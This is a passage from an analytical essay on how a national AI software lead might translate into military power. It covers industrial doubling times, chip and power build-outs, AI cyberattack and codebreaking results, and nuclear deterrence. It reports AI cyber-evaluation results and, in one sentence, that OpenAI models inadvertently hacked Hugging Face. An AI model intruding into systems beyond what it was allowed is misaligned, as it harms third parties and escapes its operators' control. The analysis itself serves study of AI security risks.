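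Both methods assume that the machines make only more machines, not weapons, so a leader that wanted missiles in the second year would have to give up some of the growth that was supposed to make it dominant in the fifth. The one-year figure is also uncertain. Forethought's appendix concludes with an expected early doubling time of "a few years", and the note says that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

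The starting stock is also small. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Forethought wrote, and a stock of 100,000 that doubled every year would take nearly seven years to reach ten million. Forethought expects existing factories to switch to making robots, which would speed up early growth. It also expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the stock, as manufacturers learn.

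### Aschenbrenner's timeline

The best-known argument for a short lag, *Situational Awareness* (2024) by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predates these estimates. Aschenbrenner predicted that billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he put at 20 to 30 years of military technology. By his count, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had tens of thousands dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

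The Gulf War is good evidence of what a technological lead is worth once trained units have the weapons. The coalition's stealth aircraft, guided bombs and night sights were already in service when it began, so the war is not evidence of how long it takes to get from a design to a unit that can use it. For that step, Aschenbrenner relied on rapidly multiplying robot factories that would make millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He thought economic growth might reach the tens of per cent a year. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in about 2.6 years, which is longer than Forethought's estimate of the doubling time for robots. He thought a lead of months might be decisive, but mainly through means that need few factories, such as hacking.

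### How long things take to build now

All these figures assume that AI can already do most of the work, whereas current lead times show what companies can do today with plenty of money and urgent demand. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, said that a new plant takes two to three years to build. Raising it to full output takes another one to two years. TSMC was already bringing its schedules forward because AI companies wanted more chips than it could make. Even so, its second Arizona plant was fully built by April 2026 but will not begin volume production until the second half of 2027. At TSMC's pace, a leader that ordered a chip plant in year 1 would have it at full output between year 4 and year 6, whereas the earlier timeline has large-scale production starting in year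 3.

The leader could divert chips from existing plants in the meantime, and TSMC is converting some of its older production tools to make newer chips. But TSMC prioritizes Taiwan for each new generation of chips, because the plants have to work closely with the company's researchers. So if America leads, the slowest part of its build-out depends on an island that China claims and could blockade or bombard.

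Electricity is another constraint. Delivery times for gas turbines have stretched to five years, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). By August, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was scheduling deliveries for 2031 (Jaffe, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, 2026). An International Energy Agency survey found waits of two to three years for cables and up to four years for large power transformers, according to Industrial News' *Increasing infrastructure needs impacting transmission grid development*. The average wait for large transformers was 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, according to Quartz (2026).

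These waits are partly queues, so a government that believed the country's survival was at stake could shorten its own wait by taking the next turbines off the production line ahead of other customers. Some builders have moved quickly despite the shortages. The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A whole economy can't match that pace, because a single favoured site reaches it by taking equipment that others wanted.

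Build times vary even more among weapons. Shipyards need several years to build a destroyer or a nuclear submarine, even when they are already building others of the same class. Missile production depends on specialised suppliers of rocket motors, explosives and guidance parts, which all have to expand together. Small drone production can grow much faster. Ukraine went from making thousands a year to more than a million within three years of the Russian invasion, largely with imported parts. A rival might therefore face many new American drones in a year or two but the same American fleet for most of a decade. How dangerous the build-out looked to the rival would depend on whether it thought drones alone could decide a war.

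### When the software leader is the weaker manufacturer

Aschenbrenner thought China could compete by stealing American algorithms and building faster. He expected electricity and industrial mobilisation to limit the largest AI projects more than chips would, and noted that over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, still treat electricity as China's main strength. China also has plenty of data centres. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 in the United States.

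So far, though, chips have held China back more than electricity has. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The estimate combines Huawei's chip sales with the site's power capacity, which was itself estimated from satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment. Only two of the other Chinese sites examined seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's present size.

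The gap in chip production is wider still. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Epoch AI's longer report puts production at 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia, and each Nvidia chip is far more powerful. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire usable domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

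China may still be better at the construction needed to turn AI into weapons. It built 95 chip plants in the 2010s, mostly for less advanced chips, while the United States built 22, according to Tom's Hardware. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen first in the United States, but think an explosion that depends on mines, power stations and robot factories is more likely to heavily involve China and the Gulf states, which have strong industrial bases and permissive regulation.

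This asymmetry both strengthens and weakens the motive for attack. A rival with the larger industrial base has more to lose if automation makes that base obsolete. But it also has a better alternative to war, because it can expect to win a long production contest if it obtains equivalent software soon enough.

### A race in output

Suppose the leader starts with a third of its rival's industrial output, and the rival's output grows by 5% a year. If the leader's output doubles every year, the ratio of its output to the rival's grows by a factor of 2/1.05, or about 1.905, each year. The ratio must triple for the leader to draw level, which takes ln 3 / ln 1.905 = 1.7 years. It must grow thirtyfold for the leader to have ten times the rival's output, which takes 5.3 years. If the leader's output doubles only every two years, these times rise to 3.7 and 11.4 years.

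It favors the leader to assume that its whole economy starts doubling on the day a model finishes training, because its farms, refineries and shipyards would not all start that soon. The lower half of this table assumes that only a twentieth of the leader's output doubles at the stated rate, while the rest grows by 5% a year.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Years to parity | Years to tenfold superiority |
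|---|---|---|---|
| The whole economy | 1 year | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| The whole economy | 2 years | 3.7 | 11.4 |
| A twentieth of it | 1 year | 5.8 | 9.9 |
| A twentieth of it | 2 years | 12.5 | 21.4 |

A delay before the doubling starts lengthens every estimate. If capable robots arrive three years after the software lead, and both economies grow by 5% until then, the most favourable case becomes 4.7 years to parity and 8.3 years to tenfold superiority.

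The leader gains far less if the rival can copy its software. Suppose the rival gets equivalent models seven months after the leader, and its economy then doubles every year as well. By then the leader will have climbed from a third of the rival's output to just under half, and it will stay there. The leader would need a head start of 1.7 years to match the rival's output and 5.3 years to reach ten times as much. The present software gap is much too short for that, so a large advantage in output still depends on the lead widening or on the rival lacking the chips to use what it copied. Nobody knows how much computing power an automated economy would need, so it is hard to tell whether China's chip shortage is serious enough to hold it back.

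These growth rates also affect when an attack would make sense. In the bargaining illustration, a rival with a 60% chance of winning attacked at the start if its chances were going to fall by more than about 5.6 percentage points a year. Suppose, crudely, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. If the leader's whole economy doubles every year and the rival can't copy the software, the rival's chances fall by about 15 points a year for the first three years, so it has reason to attack early. If only a twentieth of the economy doubles each year, they fall by less than three points a year for the first three years, about five in the fourth and more than seven in the fifth. The incentive to attack then peaks several years after the software lead appears. Weapons already in service would delay that peak further, because a country can't replace its arsenal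 as fast as it raises production.

### Materials, tests and permits

Forethought omits limits on natural resources from its growth calculation for simplicity. Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has historically more than made up for scarce raw materials. That may well be right over decades, but a government deciding whether to attack is thinking about the next few years, when the leader's metals have to come mostly from existing mines and refineries. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in motors and missiles, so it could slow an American build-out without an attack by withholding them.

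Supply chains create a similar problem, because a factory can double its output only if its suppliers do too, and a shortage of one component can hold up everything else. Electrical transformers could be one such component today. Forethought concedes that a single kind of slowly improving machinery could lengthen the whole system's doubling time. Davidson and colleagues expect the steps with the shortest delays to be automated first, and think that innovation will shorten the longer delays too as AI improves. That is plausible when the delay comes from a design problem, but less so when it comes from building another transformer factory.

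Testing is harder to speed up. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that AGI could cut the time military innovation takes from decades to weeks, but only where laboratories, test ranges and production lines can keep up. Engineers would still have to make and measure new alloys and flight-test missiles. They would also have to fix problems found once weapons are in use. Lavelle cites the P-51 Mustang of the Second World War, which became a great fighter only after pilots reported its poor range and altitude performance and engineers gave it a different engine. He recommends buying cheap, short-lived weapons in steady quantities so that manufacturers get used to changing designs. If he is right, a leader in AI could shorten the lag by preparing before it has the software.

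A frightened government can remove regulation more easily. *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, by Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip plants, reports that Taiwan takes 19 months on average to design, permit and build one. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives Exyte's American figure as 38 months and attributes the difference to slow permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* cites a White House finding that the permit system is slow and unpredictable, although it protects communities and the environment. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that planning and approvals also delay grid connections for data centres. Even if America waived every rule and matched Taiwan's speed, it would still need 19 months to complete a plant, plus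 a year or two to reach full output.

The software lead might not come before the physical build-out. Davidson and colleagues describe a gradual scenario in which progress accelerates only as robots expand chip production, because better software and chip designs are not enough. They note that little strategic thinking has been done about cases in which significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion. In such a case, a rival would see chip plants and power stations being built for years before anyone had a decisive software lead. If the rival were China, many of those plants and power stations might be its own.

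## What software alone has been shown to do

If a country leading in AI could turn its software into military power without new factories, the delays in building chip plants and power stations would hardly matter. It might do so in five ways: attacking computer networks, breaking codes, analysing intelligence, planning and commanding operations, and putting better software into weapons it already has. All five need some older equipment as well as data centres to run the models, but a rich country already owns most of that. The public evidence from 2026 is mainly about cyberattack and codebreaking.

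### Cyberattack in tests and in use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic first gave about 50 partners access so that they could search their own code for flaws (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). It considered the model so dangerous that it launched this defensive programme, Project Glasswing, at a cost of more than $100 million (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

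The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, that would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that the first version of Mythos Preview AISI tested finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. The later version also completed another simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. But AISI describes the simulated networks as small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. A defence ministry has staff watching for intruders, and an attacker would first have to break into its network.

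Models have also shown this ability outside simulations. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity by September, and that OpenAI at first limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

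People using AI have been finding software flaws much faster than before. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue of flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, and that share has held steady, so the number of exploited flaws would have roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 so far in 2026.

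Google's analysts count far fewer exploited flaws, but their figure also rose. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 127 in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. The analysts attribute the rise to attackers moving quickly on serious flaws that were already public, rather than to a surge in secret new ones. After an AI agent found a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more had joined within a week. Attacks like these mostly hurt organisations that update slowly, and they are weak evidence of what a state could do to an enemy's armed forces. However, neither count would include a government's best intrusions unless somebody caught them.

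Repairs have fallen far behind discoveries. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. By 2 November, Glasswing had produced 37,966 findings, of which the ledger listed 7,349. After removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, VulnCheck was left with 5,276 real flaws. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to the software's maintainers, who had not yet fixed them. The ledger listed another 217 as fixed, a repair rate of about 4%. In the eight weeks before the count, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

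Some of this gap reflects false alarms and slow checking by people. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 of the project's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. The ledger also leaves out repairs that companies make to their own products. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws without any of them appearing there. So 217 undercounts what the project has fixed, although it shows how slowly volunteers and small teams can deal with what a model finds.

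That slowness matters for the leader's own safety. Both countries use much of the same open-source software, and Chinese models trail by only about half a year in cyber ability. If an American model found a flaw in April and nobody had repaired it by October, a Chinese model might then find it too. The leader's discoveries do little to protect it unless it can get the flaws repaired in that time.

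### Why cyberattacks rarely decide wars

An attacker can lose access to an enemy's network at any time. Access depends on a flaw, a password or a careless setting that the target can change, often in a routine update and without knowing that anyone was inside. Using the access to cause damage usually reveals it. If, for example, the target closed 10% of the attacker's remaining entry points each month, 28% would be left after a year and fewer than 1% after four years. A leader that broke into its rival's networks in month 6 of the original timeline could not count on still having access in year 5, when its first new weapons arrive, unless it kept breaking in. A better AI model makes breaking in again easier, but only while it stays better than the defender's.

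Failed attempts matter far less in espionage than in a disabling attack. A spy needs only one success, and at the 3-in-10 success rate of the early Mythos test, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one. A leader that wanted to shut down ten separate command networks at the same moment would need all ten attacks to succeed. The chance of that is 0.6% if each attack has a 6-in-10 chance of success, and only 60% if each has a 95% chance. The leader could improve these odds by breaking in beforehand and waiting, but only if the access lasted.

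Many military systems are also cut off from the internet. Weisiger (2025), a political scientist, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even AGI would have no reliable way across such an "air gap". Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, crossed one, but a general could not plan a war around doing the same to hundreds of isolated systems on a chosen day. Weisiger adds that Russia had strong reasons to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but has never disabled Ukrainian society. Russia knocked out thousands of satellite modems as the 2022 invasion began, but Ukrainian forces found other ways to communicate, and the attack on Kyiv failed.

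Defenders gain from the same models. They have the source code, they can search it before release, and one good repair can protect every user who installs it. The trouble is the installing. Power companies and hospitals run old equipment that they can't easily switch off to update, whereas an attacker may need only one machine that somebody forgot. Governments and companies expect this to get worse before it gets better:

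- In June, the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned about AI-enabled attacks that "the timeline is not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.
- In August, more than 100 companies wrote that they had only "a limited window" to strengthen their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).
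- In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave critical infrastructure up to two years before AI-powered attacks reach it, in a notice with the headline NCSC's *Cyber chief*.

These are forecasts, and several of the signatories sell the models or the defences. But the signatories agree that the period of greatest danger for defenders is close.

Even a very successful cyberattack would leave most of the enemy's forces intact. Engineers usually restore power and rebuild networks within days or weeks, so the attacker has to exploit the disruption before then. Holding territory also requires soldiers there. If the state leading in AI caused a blackout in month 6, before it had any new forces, it would have only its existing forces to exploit the brief opening.

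However, the leader only has to stop attacks on its data centres and factories to get through the window, not conquer anything. Better cyber defence would help against theft and remote sabotage, the cheapest options for a rival that wants to slow it down, but would not stop a missile. A leader that secured its networks but not its buildings might therefore leave its rival to choose between doing nothing and using open force.

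### Codebreaking and the December 2026 findings

Codebreaking could take effect faster than any of the other uses. An intelligence agency with years of intercepted encrypted messages in storage could start reading some of them the day it learned how, and the senders might never notice. Large intelligence agencies already have the interception equipment (satellites, antennas, cable taps), the storage, and the computing power that each message would require.

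Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for a new digital-signature standard. The other speeds up an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affects any system now in production. The work on HAWK took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

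The December findings are more serious because they concern encryption in use today. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. It cited recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings*).

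Many people confused this with a separate result Anthropic had published two days earlier, a theoretical quantum attack on the newer methods. Britain's NCSC said on 3 December that the two were separate. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and confirmed that it concerned algorithms now in use. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms but expected the threat to stay "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals.

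Two days later, Anthropic (2026) explained some of what had happened in a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two firms had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Even so, both have brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The companies add that "American labs are not the only research labs".

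Officials reassured the public but treated protecting government systems as urgent. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official's assurance that "bank accounts are not being drained". Three US agencies had already said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security. Britain kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems, but Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. According to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

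Two laboratories in the leading country independently found weaknesses in working cryptography, and their government knew before anyone else. This is probably the clearest public case of a software lead producing something an intelligence agency would want. How useful it is in war depends on facts that remain secret, including which algorithms are weak, how much computing power an attack needs, and whether the Chinese or Russian armed forces use those algorithms for anything important. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

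The advantage would also shrink with time. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quoted in July, argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms. The December warning gave every government a reason to switch quickly, and once a rival has switched, the leader can read only old messages and whatever the rival forgot to update.

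A state that can read its enemy's messages still needs forces to defeat it. British codebreakers read much of Germany's naval traffic in the Second World War, but the Allies still needed escorts and aircraft to sink the submarines. For the state leading in AI during the window, the main benefit may be early warning. If it could read its rival's orders, it might learn of a planned attack on its data centres in time to move air defences, or to threaten retaliation before the rival had committed itself.

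### Intelligence, planning and command

Models can also read intelligence that a country already collects but has too few analysts to study. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff based partly on interviews with senior national security figures, lists situational awareness, planning and forecasting among the abilities most likely to shift power between states. It reports that AI can already forecast world events about as accurately as experts. It also roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million AI processors, enough to write in one day several times as much text as all the books in history contain.

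Yet Pruet and colleagues do not think this output has changed the foundations of any nation's power. Either the models available when they wrote in February 2026 were not good enough, or nobody had found the right way to use them at that scale. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the first explanation may already be out of date. The second depends partly on how armed forces adopt new tools, which several of their interviewees saw as the deciding factor.

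An analyst could start using a better model within weeks if it ran on existing secure computers. The supply of data would limit what the model could do, since software can't recover what no satellite, radar or listening post recorded. Command takes longer to change because a headquarters needs working links to its units, and officers have to trust a plan enough to risk lives on it.

The size of a brilliant planner's advantage is disputable. Weisiger argues that competent enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Suppose an attacker can approach by one of two roads, and the defender can block only one and chooses it by tossing a coin. The best planner in the world would get through half the time, as would a dull one who also tossed a coin. Weisiger's historical example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, a gamble that looks like genius in hindsight.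 If French and British generals had reacted faster, they could have cut off the attacking army.

A defender who chooses by coin toss loses that protection if the attacker can see the result. Planning software might therefore be worth much more to a leader that was also reading its rival's messages or tracking its vehicles. Weisiger's argument is less convincing against this combination than against clever planning alone, although he does consider a leader that can see the whole battlefield. He answers that the enemy would attack whatever system gave the leader its advantage. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Weisiger also argues that firepower in a war between strong states is so great that no system would survive long, so an army that relied on AI would need factories to keep supplying new equipment.

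### Better software for old weapons

Public evidence is thinnest for what may be the most valuable use of AI software, improving missiles, radars and aircraft already in service. Software can make a radar better at picking out targets or help a drone keep flying when an enemy jams its signals, but it can't increase a missile's fuel or the number of missiles in stock. The leader therefore gains most if it already has large forces, as the United States does, and ample stocks of weapons.

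Software updates to weapons can arrive very quickly or very slowly. In February 1991 a timing error in an American Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia made it miss an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. Corrected software reached the base the next day. The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35 fighters for about a year from July 2023 because the software for their upgraded computers was not ready. AI can now write code far faster than the engineers on either project could, but the F-35 also needed new computers to run the software, and pilots still have to test it in flight. A country leading in AI might plausibly improve its air defences within months, though nobody outside government can say by how much. Such an improvement would directly affect whether a rival could still destroy its data centres.

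### What this means for the window

If software alone could blunt a missile attack or paralyse a rival's command within weeks, the window for preventive attack would close almost as soon as it opened. (Whether any software could do this to nuclear forces is a separate and harder question.) But a rival government that expected the leader's next model to provide such protection would have a reason to act before its release, when it had the least evidence that the danger was real.

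The evidence from 2026 better fits a weaker route. The leader can find software flaws faster than anyone can repair them, and it may be able to read some of its rivals' secrets. Neither ability has visibly made its data centres harder to bomb. Meanwhile, its companies and intelligence agencies have been saying publicly how powerful the models are.

The earlier bargaining illustration shows why that combination is awkward. In it, a rival that was receiving the whole stake attacked once it thought the chance of the shift arriving within a year was above about 14%. If news of a cyber breakthrough raises the rival's estimate from 10% to 20%, and the breakthrough does nothing to protect the leader, the rival now prefers to attack.

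If the same software has also cut the rival's chance of winning an immediate war from 60% to 40%, war is worth 3 to the rival instead of 5. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (3 − 2q), where q is the chance of the shift within a year, so the rival attacks only if q is above about 39%. In this case, the same news would not lead it to attack. With these numbers, a public demonstration is much safer for a leader that has already improved its defences.

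Rivals might not be alarmed. Weisiger thinks AGI would give its first owner smaller advantages than people suppose, and that preventive war over it should be unlikely if governments see this. By the same reasoning, military AI becomes destabilising when leaders believe the stronger claims about its advantages. China also has less drastic responses than war to what it has seen so far. It can change its encryption, repair its own software and wait a few months for its own models to catch up.

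Outsiders have little evidence to judge by. Caputo and colleagues report that the mixed warnings of early December left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was. A Chinese official would have known less than those experts when trying to decide whether the Americans had found a minor weakness or a way into China's military communications.

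## Whether a software lead can overcome nuclear retaliation

By year 8 of the original timeline, the leader could probably defeat a rival without nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the lead becomes secure only when the leader can prevent retaliation or absorb the damage. That may take much longer than fielding better conventional weapons, and if it never happens, the window for preventive attack has no clear end.

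James Fearon, whose 1995 article supplied the bargaining model, argues in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to end the protection nuclear weapons give weaker states. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on its army, economy and allies. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet a small nuclear force makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which states bid by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. On this view, even enormous economic growth from AI would give the leader little power to coerce a nuclear-armed state over that state's vital interests.

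A rival with a secure nuclear arsenal could still lose its influence abroad, though not its own territory. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, point out that America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody would have believed a threat to start a nuclear war over Ukraine. They expect a state with AGI to win proxy wars far more easily.

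To escape retaliation, the leader would have to find and destroy the rival's weapons, cut the links that carry the order to fire, or intercept whatever the rival launches. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed these tasks in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025. Any realistic plan would combine all three, because no single one is likely to work completely. The Pentagon put China's arsenal at 600 warheads in 2025, so a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 30.

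### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

The best-developed case that a software lead could overcome nuclear retaliation is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026). Pimpale argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. If interceptors then cost $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, it would make sense to keep building interceptors.

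By Pimpale's own figures, a tenfold saving would bring a $10 million interceptor down only to $1 million, the price of the missile, so the favourable ratio in the example needs a hundredfold saving. At two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, research and development makes up 28–48% of spending, and overheads such as finance and legal work make up 21–22%. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall by half to two-thirds. To reach a tenfold saving, the companies would also have to cut production spending, including welding and materials, by two-thirds to four-fifths.

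Some of that may be achievable. Pimpale gives the example of the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. Its parts may cost only a few thousand dollars, but the device can cost more than $100,000 because manufacturers spread the cost of design and testing over very few units. Paperwork and security-cleared staff also add heavily to the cost of military equipment. A large saving is therefore plausible, but the leader would still have to build and launch the hardware.

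### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. AI could improve the listening without new equipment by picking faint sounds out of sonar recordings. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only this use of AI would improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

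Pimpale disagrees about satellites. Radar satellites can detect a moving submarine's wake in certain conditions, and satellites with lasers might see as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, since satellites would reveal it only briefly. Nearly all of this is new hardware, and it has to work everywhere at once. Sanchez's finding is more convincing for technology that people can already foresee, but it is less reassuring if AI greatly speeds up science. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that America began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, plans to finish it in 2031 and expects the class to serve until late in the century. A navy that modifies its submarines on that timescale might not keep up with new ways of finding them.

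American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Chinese and Russian ones stay closer to home, where Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects new sensors and underwater drones to protect them more than threaten them. To hunt them there, America would need attack submarines, and software can't add to the number it has, which fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Fearon suggests putting those that carry missiles in large inland lakes, such as Baikal or Superior, where enemy navies can't follow.

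AI could help more with finding trucks that carry missiles, by sifting existing satellite images and intercepted signals to shrink the area the attacker has to search and bombard. China and Russia also keep most of their launchers in known garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attack might catch them there. Once the trucks disperse, the attacker would need near-continuous coverage from many more satellites. MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that armies can easily keep the trucks survivable with simple changes in how they operate them. Lalwani suggests nets over roads and decoy vehicles, neither of which requires the rival to have good AI.

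AI can also help forces hide. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, note that the technologies that could expose mobile forces might also give them new ways to deceive an attacker. RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and expects AI to act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

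The Cold War is a partial precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, adds that a secret American study in 1983 found a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos under generous assumptions. America did not attack, and the Soviet Union did not start a war to end the American advantage. But Winter-Levy doubts that a completely disarming strike was ever within reach, so the episode does not show how either country would have acted if America's advantage had been decisive.

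### Cutting the command links

Disrupting nuclear command is the task that depends most on software. America's nuclear command system consists of more than 150 systems, and much of the code is old. An attacker with excellent hacking tools might blind early-warning sensors or delay an order to fire. But the attacker could not try this on the real network first, because a failed test would reveal the flaw it exploited and might look like the start of a war.

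Even a successful attack would mainly delay retaliation. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland silos in about 10 minutes, while Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and order a response. Pimpale's rough guess is that killing those leaders might add another 10 minutes. In that time the attacker could destroy many silos, mostly with weapons it already has, but it could not hit a submarine it had not found.

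Nuclear states have also prepared for their forces losing contact with national leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, which Winter-Levy describes as a way to trigger retaliation automatically. Pimpale thinks it only passed the decision to officers in a bunker.

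A frightened rival might now fully automate the decision to retaliate. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses a proposal that America consider an AI-based response system, so that an attack on its commanders could not prevent retaliation. Goldstein and Salib expect similar measures elsewhere and add that governments could let more officers order a launch. These steps would make a disarming strike less likely to succeed but would also raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

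### Intercepting what survives

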